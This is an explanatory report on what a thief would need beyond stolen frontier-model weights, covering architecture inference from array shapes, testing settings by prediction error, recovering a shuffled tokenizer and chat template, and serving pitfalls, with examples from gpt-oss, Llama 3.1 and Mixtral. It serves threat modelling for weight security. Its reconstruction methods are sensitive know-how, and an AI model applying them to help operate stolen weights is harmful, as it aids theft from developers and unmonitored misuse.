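# What a thief needs besides the weights to use a stolen frontier model

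## Weights and the other parts of a working AI system

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. To train it, a developer runs a very large amount of text through the program and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the output becomes useful. Training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, costs so much that the finished weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and companies and governments worry that they will be stolen. However, stealing the weights does not necessarily give a thief a usable AI system.

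What else a thief needs to use a stolen model depends on what they took along with the weights. Running the model requires suitable chips and software that performs the right calculations with the weights, and the software needs several smaller files to do so correctly. Some of these parts have free public equivalents, while others work with only one model.

### What a weight file contains

Many developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) publish them in a format called safetensors. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, describes the layout in its technical documentation, *Crate safetensors*. The first 8 bytes give the length of a header. The header lists every array of numbers in the file by name, with its number type, shape and position, and may include free-form text. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The file contains no program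 because Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle, an older format that can run arbitrary code on the computer that opens it.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* reproduces one entry from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for an array named "h.10.ln_1.weight" that holds 768 numbers of 32 bits each. An engineer would guess from the name that the array belongs to layer 10 and to a step called layer normalization. The entry does not specify the calculation that uses those numbers. Frontier companies may use their own formats, but a file of weights alone would similarly contain arrays and probably labels.

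### One request, step by step

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with all of its parts, so it is a convenient example. Newer models outperform it, but they depend on the same kinds of parts. Suppose a user of a coding tool built on this model asks which file in a folder is the largest.

The user's question first reaches the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when to continue or stop. The harness is not part of the weight file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's question, then sends all of this to a server.

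On the server, a chat template combines system, user, assistant and tool messages into one continuous stream of text, separated by markers in an exact layout. The model can tell an instruction from a question or a tool's output only by these markers. The template is stored outside the weight file, although the weights have been trained to work with it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a layout called harmony, which also sorts the model's output into channels for reasoning, tool calls and final answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that using the format correctly is critical for the model's best performance, which includes deleting the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. In the readme of its harmony software, OpenAI warns that the model "will not work correctly" without the format.

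Small pieces of text in that layout can greatly affect a model's accuracy. A short phrase in the system message sets how long gpt-oss reasons before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI measured 56.3% accuracy for gpt-oss-120b at the low setting and 95.8% at the high one, using the same weights and no tools.

The next part is the tokenizer, the table and rules that turn text into numbered units called tokens, and back. A token may stand for a word, part of a word or one of the template's markers, and the table for gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens. The weight file holds a row of 2,880 numbers for each token but identifies the rows only by position. The table that links each row to a piece of text is in a separate file. With another model's table, the software would feed in the wrong rows and translate the output into the wrong words.

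The rows then pass through the architecture, the sequence of calculations in which the weights are used. In gpt-oss-120b this sequence has 36 layers. Each layer begins with attention, a step that lets the calculation for one token draw on the tokens before it. After attention comes a mixture-of-experts block, which uses only a selected part of its weights for each token. A small array called the router gives each of 128 "experts" (separate groups of weights) a score for the token at hand, and the software runs only the four with the highest scores. If x is the token's current row of numbers, E₁ to E₄ are the chosen experts and s₁ to s₄ their scores, the block computes

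y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).

Because most experts stay idle, each token uses about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights.

The weight file contains the router and the experts, but not the order of the calculations, which is in program code. The code builds this particular model according to a configuration, a small file of settings. Some of these settings have no array of their own in the weight file, such as the rule that the router chooses four experts and the rule that attention in alternate layers covers a band of only 128 tokens.

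Serving software loads the weights onto chips and runs the model to answer many requests at once. It also maintains the KV cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text in a conversation so that the model need not repeat that work for every new token. The weight file contains neither the serving software nor the cache, which the software builds during each conversation.

After the last layer, one more array from the weight file produces a score for each of the 201,088 tokens. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again for the next one. Developers use the word "inference" for running a trained model in this way. A file of generation settings can guide the choice of token and list the tokens at which output should stop. In gpt-oss this file is 177 bytes long, and OpenAI had to amend it so that output stops at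 the marker for a tool call. Without that stop, the system could keep generating text past the call before the tool had run.

In this example, the model's first output is such a call, a request to list the files in the folder with their sizes. The model cannot execute the command itself, so the harness does, then appends the result to the conversation and runs everything through the template, the tokenizer and the layers again. This time the model names the largest file and requests no tool, so the harness returns control to the user. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so the harness must also shorten the conversation before it exceeds the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one inference call.

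### Sizes and substitutes

The weights are far larger than any other file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, put frontier models in the terabytes, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's Claude as a terabyte-sized file. Some open-weight models have since reached that size. gpt-oss-120b is far smaller, partly because OpenAI used quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits each. Its 114.7 billion expert-block weights take 4.25 bits each, or about 61 gigabytes, and the rest of the model brings the total to about 65 gigabytes.

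The file sizes in the table come from the download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, except that of the architecture code, which comes from a public copy of *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a Chinese open-weight model.

| Part | In the weight file? | Example size | Public substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 65 GB; terabytes at the frontier | Open-weight models, usually some months behind |
| Architecture code | No | 79 kB and 53 kB (two files) | Yes, where the design follows a published one |
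| Configuration | No | 2 kB | Only for a model of the same design |
| Tokenizer | No | 28 MB | Only if the developer has published the same table |
| Chat template | No | 17 kB | Only if the developer has published the same layout |
| Generation settings | No | 177 bytes | Common defaults |
| Serving software | No | Varies | Yes, several free programs |
| Harness | No | Varies | Yes, several free programs |
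| Chips | No (hardware) | One 80 GB processor for gpt-oss-120b | For rent or sale |

The small files for gpt-oss-120b add up to about 28 megabytes, or 0.04% of the size of the weights, and nearly all of that is the tokenizer. They are important despite their size because they include the parts that a stranger cannot simply replace, since those parts have to match what the developer did in training.

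Serving software and harnesses are more interchangeable. The download page for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, includes a short command that starts the model in SGLang, a free serving program. Codex is open source, and Bolin explains that users can point it at any server that follows the same interface. The newsletter writer rickhigh lists two more harnesses with published code, Grok Build and DeepSeek Harness. Even model-specific parts can draw on earlier work. One of the two Kimi code files has "deepseek" in its name, which suggests that its developer built on a competitor's published design, and the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o. A closed frontier model could depart further from public designs, but outsiders can't tell how far without seeing one.

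### A bare weight file or a deployment package

"Stealing the weights" can mean taking only the weight file, which contains the arrays, or taking a deployment package, which also includes the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and serving code. A thief with the package needs chips and some competence, while a thief with only the weight file also has to work out or replace the missing parts described above. In the LessWrong discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that this could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contained.

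The same participant thought the bare-file scenario unrealistic, since thieves would probably get important parts of the code as well. Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. These are informal opinions, one from a forum and the other from a post that Banerjee calls hastily written, but the reasoning is sound. A system that answers requests needs access to every part, and published models usually come with the weights, configuration and tokenizer in a single folder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) likewise treats weights, algorithms and inference data as assets that one facility must protect together.

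RAND argues that the large size of the weights makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. The supporting files take up only a few megabytes, so they lack this protection, and an intruder who had moved terabytes unnoticed would have little trouble taking them too. Many more employees also need to know the architecture than need to read the full weights, and an engineer can memorize much of it.

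A thief might still get only the weights, either by reaching a storage system that holds nothing else or by buying an incomplete copy from someone. Defenders could make this more likely by keeping the parts on separate systems. But it is more prudent for defenders to assume that a thief will get the deployment package.

### RAND's two prerequisites

RAND's 2024 report concentrates on weights because they combine everything that makes a frontier model hard to produce: computing power, training data and improvements in method. Reproducing such weights would require all three, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND argued that a thief who had the weights would face "only two prerequisites" before using the model without restrictions or monitoring.

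Besides the weights, a thief would need computing power for inference, which RAND estimated at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the architecture. RAND considered it harder to secure than the weights, but added that a thief might infer it from their structure, so the weight file alone could be enough. The dollar figures date from the GPT-4 generation and are now out of date, and a price per token leaves out what it takes to assemble the chips for a much larger model. The broader view that a thief needs little besides the weights has lasted longer. In another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote that a frontier weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability".

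Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, made the claim more cautiously in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo said that a thief may need the exact architecture and "can't always fully infer that from the weights", and that deploying the model takes some understanding of machine learning. But Nevo called these needs "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

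That comparison is probably right, but the training bill it uses is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the missing parts cost $2 million to supply, they would come to 1% of Gemini Ultra's reported training cost. A state could easily afford that, but a small criminal group might be unable to raise the money or find the specialists it needs. RAND makes the claim in a chapter on the scope of its study, to explain why it concentrates on weights, and does not test it there. The chapter does not mention the tokenizer, the chat template, the serving software or the harness as things a thief would need. Most of those omissions matter little if the thief has a full deployment package. If the thief has only the weights file, RAND's claim depends heavily on its suggestion that the architecture "might be inferred", which Nevo was less sure about.

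## Reconstructing architecture, tokenizer and chat format from a bare weight file

RAND suggested that a thief might infer a model's architecture from its weights. Researchers can test this on a published model by setting its configuration aside, working out as much as possible from the arrays, and comparing the result with the real settings. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, suits this test because its design is simple and well documented. Frontier models are much larger and probably less conventional, so a thief should expect a harder job with them.

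### Reading the arrays of Llama 3.1 8B

Ollama, a company that distributes models to run on personal computers, publishes the name and shape of every array in Dolphin 3.0, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that an outside group trained further. One entry, "blk.0.attn_q.weight", has a shape of 4,096 by 4,096. In the name, "blk.0" means block 0, the first layer, and "attn_q" means the query array of the attention step. Attention multiplies each token's row of numbers by three arrays to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and adds in more of an earlier token's value the more closely its key matches. A fourth array turns the result back into a row of the original width.

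Attention runs as several smaller parallel calculations called heads. In many recent models, a few query heads share one key head and one value head, which makes the KV cache smaller. This design, called grouped-query attention, is visible in the file because the key and value arrays are narrower than the query array.

The table compares what an engineer could read from Dolphin's arrays with the Llama 3.1 8B settings in a configuration file on Hugging Face. The embedding array holds a row for each token.

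| Feature | Evidence in the arrays | Public setting |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Embedding array has 128,258 rows | 128,256 tokens |
| Width | Each of those rows has 4,096 numbers | 4,096 |
| Layers | Block names run from 0 to 31 | 32 |
| Feed-forward size | Two arrays per layer measure 4,096 by 14,336 | 14,336 |
| Grouped attention | Queries take 4,096 numbers per token, keys 1,024 | 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads |
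| Input and output arrays | The file has a separate array for each | Separate |

Everything matches except the vocabulary, to which Dolphin's makers added two tokens. The shapes therefore reveal even a small change made after Meta's release.

A thief can also use the sizes to check that no array is missing. Each layer of the original model holds 218,112,000 numbers. Thirty-two layers, two vocabulary arrays of 525,336,576 numbers each and a final normalization array of 4,096 add up to 8,030,261,248. At two bytes per number, that makes 16,060,522,496 bytes, which matches the total in the index file of Hugging Face's *Trained with Unsloth*, a user's retrained model with the same layout.

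A developer could strip out the array names. One participant in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* expected that a thief might still guess the layers from the sizes and order of the arrays. This nearly works for Llama. The same sequence of nine array shapes repeats 32 times, so the model has 32 layers. Within a layer, four pairs of arrays have identical shapes: query and output, key and value, the two wide feed-forward arrays, and the two normalization arrays. If every layer keeps the same order, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign them, and a thief could try them all.

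Quantization can disguise the shapes of the weight arrays. In a quantized Llama-type model on Hugging Face, an array with 8,192 columns appears to have 1,024, because the file packs eight 4-bit numbers into each 32-bit slot. The file also contains arrays of scaling factors, so an engineer who has worked with quantized models would recognize the packing and undo it.

### Settings that the shapes do not fix

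A copy of this model's settings in Meta's own format, also on Hugging Face, is a single line with ten entries. The arrays supply five of them: the width, the number of layers, the vocabulary size and two entries used only to calculate the feed-forward size. The other five are not in the arrays: the number of query heads, the number of key-value heads, a normalization constant, the base of the position encoding and a switch for position scaling.

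The array shapes show that there are four query heads for every key-value head, but they don't show the size of each head. They would fit 32 query heads of 128 numbers, 64 heads of 64, or 16 heads of 256. Related models also differ in head size. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists heads of 128 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but heads of 64 for Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's original arrays don't reveal the size, but the Ollama file does, because the software that converted it added a small array of 64 position-encoding factors, one for each pair of numbers in a head.

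Position encoding itself takes more explanation. Llama handles word order by treating each head's query and key as pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For a token at position m, pair number i (counting from 0) turns through

angle = m × b^(−2i/d),

where d is the head size and b is a constant called the base. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, explains that Meta raised the base to 500,000 to support longer texts. At that setting the slowest pair needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. At 10,000, the default in the configuration code of EasyDeL, a free software library, it needs about 54,000.

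Llama 3.1 also slows some of the rotations further to handle long documents. Pairs that take more than 8,192 tokens for a full turn rotate eight times more slowly, pairs that take fewer than 2,048 keep their speed, and pairs in between rotate at a blend of the two speeds. None of these constants affects the shape of any array.

The feed-forward block has a similar gap. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for the version that Llama-style models use:

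MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x].

The file contains the three arrays, W_gate, W_up and W_down, but not the activation function, SiLU. This is a nonlinear function that the model applies between multiplications, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Some developers use a different function. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) lists SiLU for Llama and Microsoft's Phi-3, and GELU for Google's Gemma 2.

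Normalization keeps the numbers in a row from growing too large or small by dividing the row by √(mean of x² + ε). The file holds the multipliers applied after this division but not ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. ε is 0.00001 in Llama 3.1 and 0.000001 by default in EasyDeL. An engineer also can't tell from the array shapes whether the software normalizes before or after each block. Gemma 2 does both, which an engineer could suspect from the extra arrays.

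Newer designs have more settings of this kind, such as the number of experts per token and the attention windows in gpt-oss. IBM's Granite also multiplies what each block adds by 0.22 and rescales the final scores by a factor of 6.

Two files with matching arrays can therefore hold different models. One model on Hugging Face has exactly the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B but uses a base of 150,000,000 and no scaling. Another on Ollama has embedding and key arrays of the same shape as Llama's but follows Google's Gemma 3 design, with a base of 10,000.

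### Testing the known options

A thief who lacks these settings can still try the likely ones and measure which work. The measure is the model's prediction error on ordinary text. For a passage of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A program that guessed evenly among 128,256 tokens would have an error of 11.8. A working model of Llama's size has an error of roughly 2 on ordinary English. Training adjusted the weights to make this error small under one particular set of calculations, so other calculations nearly always make it larger.

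The forum participant described the same approach for activation functions, saying that if a model used a standard function in every layer, it "wouldn't take very long" to try the candidates and compare benchmark results. Each trial takes one run over a short text, and published designs offer only a handful of options for most settings.

Some mistakes are harder to detect than others. If the software divides the heads in the wrong places, it combines unrelated numbers, and the output is likely to be useless. A wrong ε may barely change the output. Other errors appear only in long texts. A 4,096-token attention window has no effect on a 1,000-token passage, and Llama 3.1's position scaling has very little. A thief who tested only short passages could therefore miss errors that make the model worse on long documents, the kind that coding agents and research tools work with.

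The search also becomes harder when several settings are wrong at once. Suppose a design has ten unknown settings with four plausible options each. If each correct choice lowers the error by itself, 40 trials are enough. If the error stays near chance until all ten are right, there are 4¹⁰ combinations to search, or about a million. Real models probably fall between these cases, since some mistakes leave the model partly working and others ruin its output. The participant who proposed testing activation functions thought a frontier model would have too many arrays for pure brute force.

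Research on a related problem shows how clearly a correct guess can stand out. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) reconstructs tiny networks from their outputs, without the weights. In one test, the remaining error for a layer stayed above 0.0002 while the guessed layer size was too small, then dropped by a factor of more than 100 million at the correct size. However, that network had only 40 inputs and a few dozen neurons, and a thief can already read layer sizes from a weight file.

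The release of Mixtral 8x7B gives a better idea of how outsiders manage with a real language model. On Friday, December 8, 2023, the French company Mistral AI posted a link to an 87-gigabyte download with no explanation, as Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts*. Official code for running the model followed on Monday, according to Interconnects, an AI newsletter. By then DiscoResearch, a group of outside developers, had already written its own. The change log of its *mixtral-7b-8expert* (2023) shows model code on December 9. The group's model page, *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert*, credits an even earlier version by another developer and reports 71.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

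The volunteers had advantages that a thief might lack. Mixtral resembled a model that Mistral had already published, and the download's name, "Mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen", revealed the number of experts and the length of text the model could handle. Even so, they mistakenly changed the mixture-of-experts calculation to follow equations from other papers, and their benchmark scores rose by a few percent. A user then noticed that the answers had become worse, and the developers concluded that the change did not match Mistral's implementation. The person who started the forum discussion had asked whether thieves would end up with an "inferior bizarro model". A thief seems quite likely to end up with a slightly inferior model whenever two possible implementations get similar scores.

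### Operations that outsiders have never seen

Trial and error works only if the correct option is among those the thief tries. DeepSeek V3 shows what a new operation looks like in a weight file. Its attention step, multi-head latent attention, differs from the ordinary kind that Llama uses. According to the dimensions in *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of inference speed, the model compresses each token's keys and values into 512 numbers that all 128 heads share. Further arrays expand these numbers for each head. Another 64 numbers carry the token's position and bypass the compression.

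An engineer who knew only ordinary attention would find arrays of unfamiliar shapes where the key and value arrays should be. The shapes would help somewhat, because if one array produces 512 numbers and another takes in 512, the first probably feeds the second. But the shapes don't show that 64 numbers should take a separate route, or that the rotation for position applies only to them. DeepSeek has published this method, so an engineer can now try it, but a closed developer would have no reason to publish its equivalent.

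Even a small new design feature can cause a thief trouble. Llama 3.1 introduced a new form of position scaling in July 2024. Software of the time expected a scaling setting with two fields and stopped with an error when it met one with five, as TroyDoesAI notes in *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*. Someone who had stolen the weights a month earlier would not have found this rule among the known options. An operation without arrays of its own is worse still for a thief, because nothing in the file would show that it had been left out. The only sign would be that the model performed worse than expected, which the thief could check against the benchmark scores that developers publish.

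Prediction error gives some guidance even here, since a guess close to the real operation should produce less error than a distant one. But someone has to come up with the guess, which takes research because there is no list of candidates to search. A well-funded thief might instead insert a familiar operation and train the model further until it adapts, which would take computing power and probably reduce quality somewhat.

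Recent studies of what weights reveal address related questions. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), for example, gives a language model all 124,098 trained parameters of a small image classifier and asks what kind of images the classifier learned from. The prompt supplies the image size and the number of outputs, so the task tests whether the model can infer the training data rather than the architecture.

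### Recovering the tokenizer

To measure prediction error, a thief has to feed in text, which requires the table that links each row of the embedding array to a piece of text. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) includes a short proof that shuffling the rows of the embedding and output arrays in the same way, and renumbering the tokens to match, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This holds because the layers in between use only the rows, not the token numbers.

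A model with the wrong token numbering is practically useless, even if every other part is correct. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tests a privacy scheme that replaces every ordinary token with another according to a secret table, so that a cloud provider cannot read its customers' text. Without retraining, this substitution lowered Llama 3 8B's average score on seven benchmarks from 64.8% to 24.8%. The model scored 25.2% on MMLU, about what guessing among four answers would give, and fell from 75.9% to 1.2% on a set of school mathematics problems.

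Developers often reuse public tokenizers, in which case the thief would not need to reconstruct one. Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary from 100,000 tokens of OpenAI's public tiktoken tokenizer and 28,000 new ones. Phi-3 uses Llama 2's tokenizer, and the Gemma-style model with Llama-sized arrays appears to use Llama 3's. The number of rows in the embedding matrix narrows the search, since few public tokenizers have about 128,000 entries. If the architecture was already correct, loading the right tokenizer would sharply reduce prediction error, but if both were wrong, fixing only one would help little.

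When a closed developer has its own tokenizer, outsiders can still observe some of its behavior. Commercial services charge by the token, so customers see how many tokens their texts use. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) examines how the price of the same text can change depending on how it is divided into tokens. Token counts can also help to roughly identify a tokenizer. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokenizer averaged 3.94 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Counts can help to rule out candidates or find token boundaries, but they do not show which row of the embedding array belongs to which piece of text.

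A thief would then have to work out the table from the weights. The most relevant research comes from privacy engineers, who have studied whether someone can undo a secret shuffling of tokens. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) write in *DeepInvert* that shuffling alone gives limited protection, because an attacker can often identify the rows by matching them to a public model's embeddings. Rows for related words tend to relate to each other in similar ways across models. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) relies on this similarity to move tokens between models of different widths, although it starts from tokens whose meaning is known in both.

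Measured success rates differ widely, largely because the studies used different set-ups. Huang and colleagues recovered 73.5% of tokens from a defence that shuffles and mixes embeddings, where the best earlier attack recovered 26.2%. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and can practise on similar models with known answers. Kim and Kang tested attacks on their own scheme, including some by an observer who had the model's weights, and none recovered more than 0.22% of the tokens. They chose a table that replaces each token with another of similar meaning, which misleads anyone who matches rows by similarity.

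An ordinary private tokenizer is closer to the easier case, because its developer did not design it to mislead. But both studies used models whose original vocabulary was public. A thief with a frontier model might know neither the token list nor a closely related model. A token table with a quarter of its entries wrong would still garble most sentences.

The most frequent tokens may be the hardest to identify by their rows. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, found that its method failed most often on "the", the comma, "and" and "of", because the rows for such tokens lie very close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to tell apart. Frequency could partly make up for this. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) points out that text under a fixed token shuffle is a substitution cipher,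 in which common tokens remain common. A thief with a working architecture could generate plenty of such text with the model. Once most of the table was right, context would help fill in the rest.

A thief could instead retrain the model on a new table, but Kim and Kang's results suggest this has limits. After about 12 hours of training on four chips, Llama 3 8B regained 82% of its original average score with their carefully chosen table. With a random table it regained only 57%, and random guessing accounts for much of that. A thief who didn't know what the rows meant would start from something like the random table. Longer training would presumably do better, but would be a large project for a frontier model.

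Many developers' tokenizers are a weak barrier to a thief, and published ones are no barrier. A private tokenizer could delay a thief for some time, unless the thief got the tokenizer file along with the weights.

### Recovering the chat template

A thief who has the architecture and tokenizer can produce text with the model, but prompts for a chat model should also follow its template. Only post-trained models have this requirement. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page distinguishes a pretrained version, which continues text, from an instruction-tuned one for dialogue.

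The template's markers are special tokens that never occur in ordinary text. Llama 3.1 has 256 of them, numbered from 128,000. The Hugging Face settings for a model based on the instruction-tuned version list one token that starts a text and three that stop generation. A Cohere model listed on Ollama has markers that open a turn, identify the chatbot as the speaker, enclose reasoning and introduce an action such as a tool call.

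Dolphin's makers added two tokens and used one of them, number 128,256, as the stop signal, so software that uses Meta's original stop tokens would keep generating text past the end of the answer.

A wrong chat template generally does less damage than a wrong tokenizer, because the model still receives real words in a sensible order. It may answer fluently but confuse an instruction with a quotation, skip its reasoning or fail to call a tool. The gap between gpt-oss-120b's mathematics scores at its low and high reasoning settings suggests that the loss can still be large on difficult tasks.

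The template is also easier to infer than the tokenizer. Post-training made the model assign a high probability to certain markers in certain places, so the thief can compare layouts by prediction error, just as for the architecture. The embedding array also hints at which special tokens are in use, because the rows for those that training never used tend to stay close to their starting values. Most published templates contain the same roles of system, user, assistant and tool, so the thief knows what to look for. The finer conventions are harder to find this way, such as how the developer formats a list of tools or whether it removes old reasoning from a conversation. They matter most for long tasks with many tool calls, where frontier models are most valuable.

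### The forum estimate and the reply to it

The only explicit estimate of how long all this would take is the forum guess mentioned earlier, from many person-months to millions of person-years. The participant who made it expected most of that time to go into reinventing the developer's algorithms. For comparison, the same person recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took considerable effort, even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from.

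The range is so wide because it covers two tasks. If the model is assembled from published parts, the thief can test known options, and even the lower figure may be too high. Volunteers had a usable version of Mixtral in a day, although they had more information than a bare file provides. Automation should shorten this work further, since every trial produces a score that a program can check.

If a model has several unpublished operations, the thief has to do research to reconstruct them, and how much work that takes depends on how unusual they are. But the upper estimate of a million person-years, or 10,000 people working for a century, is hard to believe. It is far more labour than any AI company has put into designing its models. The thief would also start with the finished arrays, which show the size of every part and can be used to test every idea, so even thousands of person-years would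 be a pessimistic estimate for repeating one company's inventions.

Another participant replied that for a thief who also had part of the code, "figuring out the architecture isn't too hard". The reply is persuasive because even a fragment of code could reveal the details that are hardest to find by testing. A few lines would be enough to show that the attention step processes 64 numbers separately, or that the software multiplies each block's output by 0.22. Some file formats store other information with the weights, which makes it difficult to take the weights alone. The Dolphin file on Ollama contains the settings and the full token table alongside the arrays, and the Mistral model known as Miqu leaked in 2024 in the same kind of format.

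Storing the code apart from the weights therefore protects a developer mainly to the extent that its design contains operations nobody has published.

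## Serving software and the errors made in running someone else's model

A thief with a full deployment package, or with good replacements for the missing parts, could get a stolen model to produce text, but running it at a useful speed and at full quality depends on the serving software. Outsiders who run open-weight models often make mistakes when serving them, even with the weights, the documentation and, in many cases, the developer's help.

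### What serving software does

Frontier models are too large for one chip. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a technical note from the makers of vLLM, a free serving program. At 4.25 bits per weight, which gpt-oss-120b uses for its expert weights, Kimi K3 would fill about 1.5 terabytes. Serving software can put different layers on different chips, split each array across chips, or distribute the experts among them. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results many times for every token.

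The software also groups requests into batches. To produce one token for one user, a chip must read all the weights in use from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the chip processes tokens for 50 users together, it can use many of the weights it reads for several users at once. Conversations start and end at different times, so the software has to add and remove requests while the batch is running.

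Each conversation also needs its own KV cache. For every token, the cache holds a key and a value for each key-value head in each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per number, that comes to

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token.

A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 13.1 gigabytes of memory, nearly as much as the model's 16.1 gigabytes of weights. Serving software divides this memory into small blocks, frees them when a conversation ends, and lets requests that begin with the same text share blocks.

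In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer that contains experts also requires the software to send every token to the chips that hold its chosen experts and collect the results. If many tokens in a batch go to the same expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the others wait.

Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so most of the arithmetic uses 16 bits or fewer. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 32 and 64 it can represent only multiples of 0.25, and between 4,096 and 8,192 only multiples of 32. Only some steps tolerate this rounding, and the weight file does not show which ones.

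### Free engines and new designs

Anyone can download software that does all of this. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, vLLM provides a compressed KV cache, methods for dividing long texts among chips, and several low-precision number formats. The rival SGLang project keeps a list called *Day-0 Model Support* of models its software could run on the day they were released. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) describes one such launch, of a model with a new attention design and 4-bit expert weights.

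When serving software supports a model on release day, the work usually began earlier, with the developer's help. Kimi K3's attention design did not fit the way vLLM shared cached text between requests, so Moonshot contributed code and vLLM's developers changed a core part of their cache, as vLLM (2026) explained five days before the release. Early support can also be incomplete. The vLLM release that introduced DeepSeek V4 listed a fix for leaking tokens and a limit on the activation values in one of the experts. Someone working from the weights alone could easily leave out a limit like that.

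It is hard to estimate how long unaided work on a design this new would take, because developers who publish weights want people to be able to run them and tend to help. Volunteers got Mixtral running in a day, but a less familiar design like Kimi K3's would probably take a skilled team weeks without documentation, and longer to run efficiently. A thief would not have to write all the serving software, though. vLLM can run some models through ordinary model code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, as it did for Google's VaultGemma. A thief with a correct but slow implementation of the model could use this route to get vLLM's batching and cache management.

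The developer's own serving code would save a thief more work, provided that the thief's chips and network resembled the developer's.

### The same model on different hosts

Many companies rent out access to the same open-weight models, so researchers can compare how well different organizations run identical weights. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested several models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's scores differed between hosts. The largest reported gap was for GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, which scored around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

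Much of that gap comes from failed requests. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times before counting an error as a wrong answer, so a host that limited how often customers could send requests scored badly even if its copy of the model was perfect. A thief with a private server would not have this problem, but could easily repeat some of the other mistakes. Several hosts cut answers off too early, because gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete the test properly and they allowed fewer. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the reasoning setting did not reach gpt-oss, so the model scored the same at its low, medium and high levels.

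Epoch AI also found that hosts ran GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older and more established Qwen3. New models tend to have bugs that users report and engineers fix. A thief would be running a new model without these public reports and fixes.

Other comparisons of gpt-oss-120b found smaller differences. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the 2025 AIME mathematics competition 32 times on each host. Durner notes that, in the company's results, Bedrock was about 10% behind the leading hosts on AIME and 6.3 percentage points behind on GPQA-Diamond, although its scores later improved. Durner also tested the smaller gpt-oss-20b on security tasks and sometimes found a difference of 10 points or more between two combinations of chip and software.

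*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosts of gpt-oss-120b. Six offered versions labelled "Turbo" or 8-bit, and the paper classed the other 13 as full precision. The six scored 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 9 points lower on the AIME. The labels are doubtful, because OpenAI released most of this model's weights in about 4 bits, but the scores still suggest that a model loses accuracy when hosts change it to make it faster.

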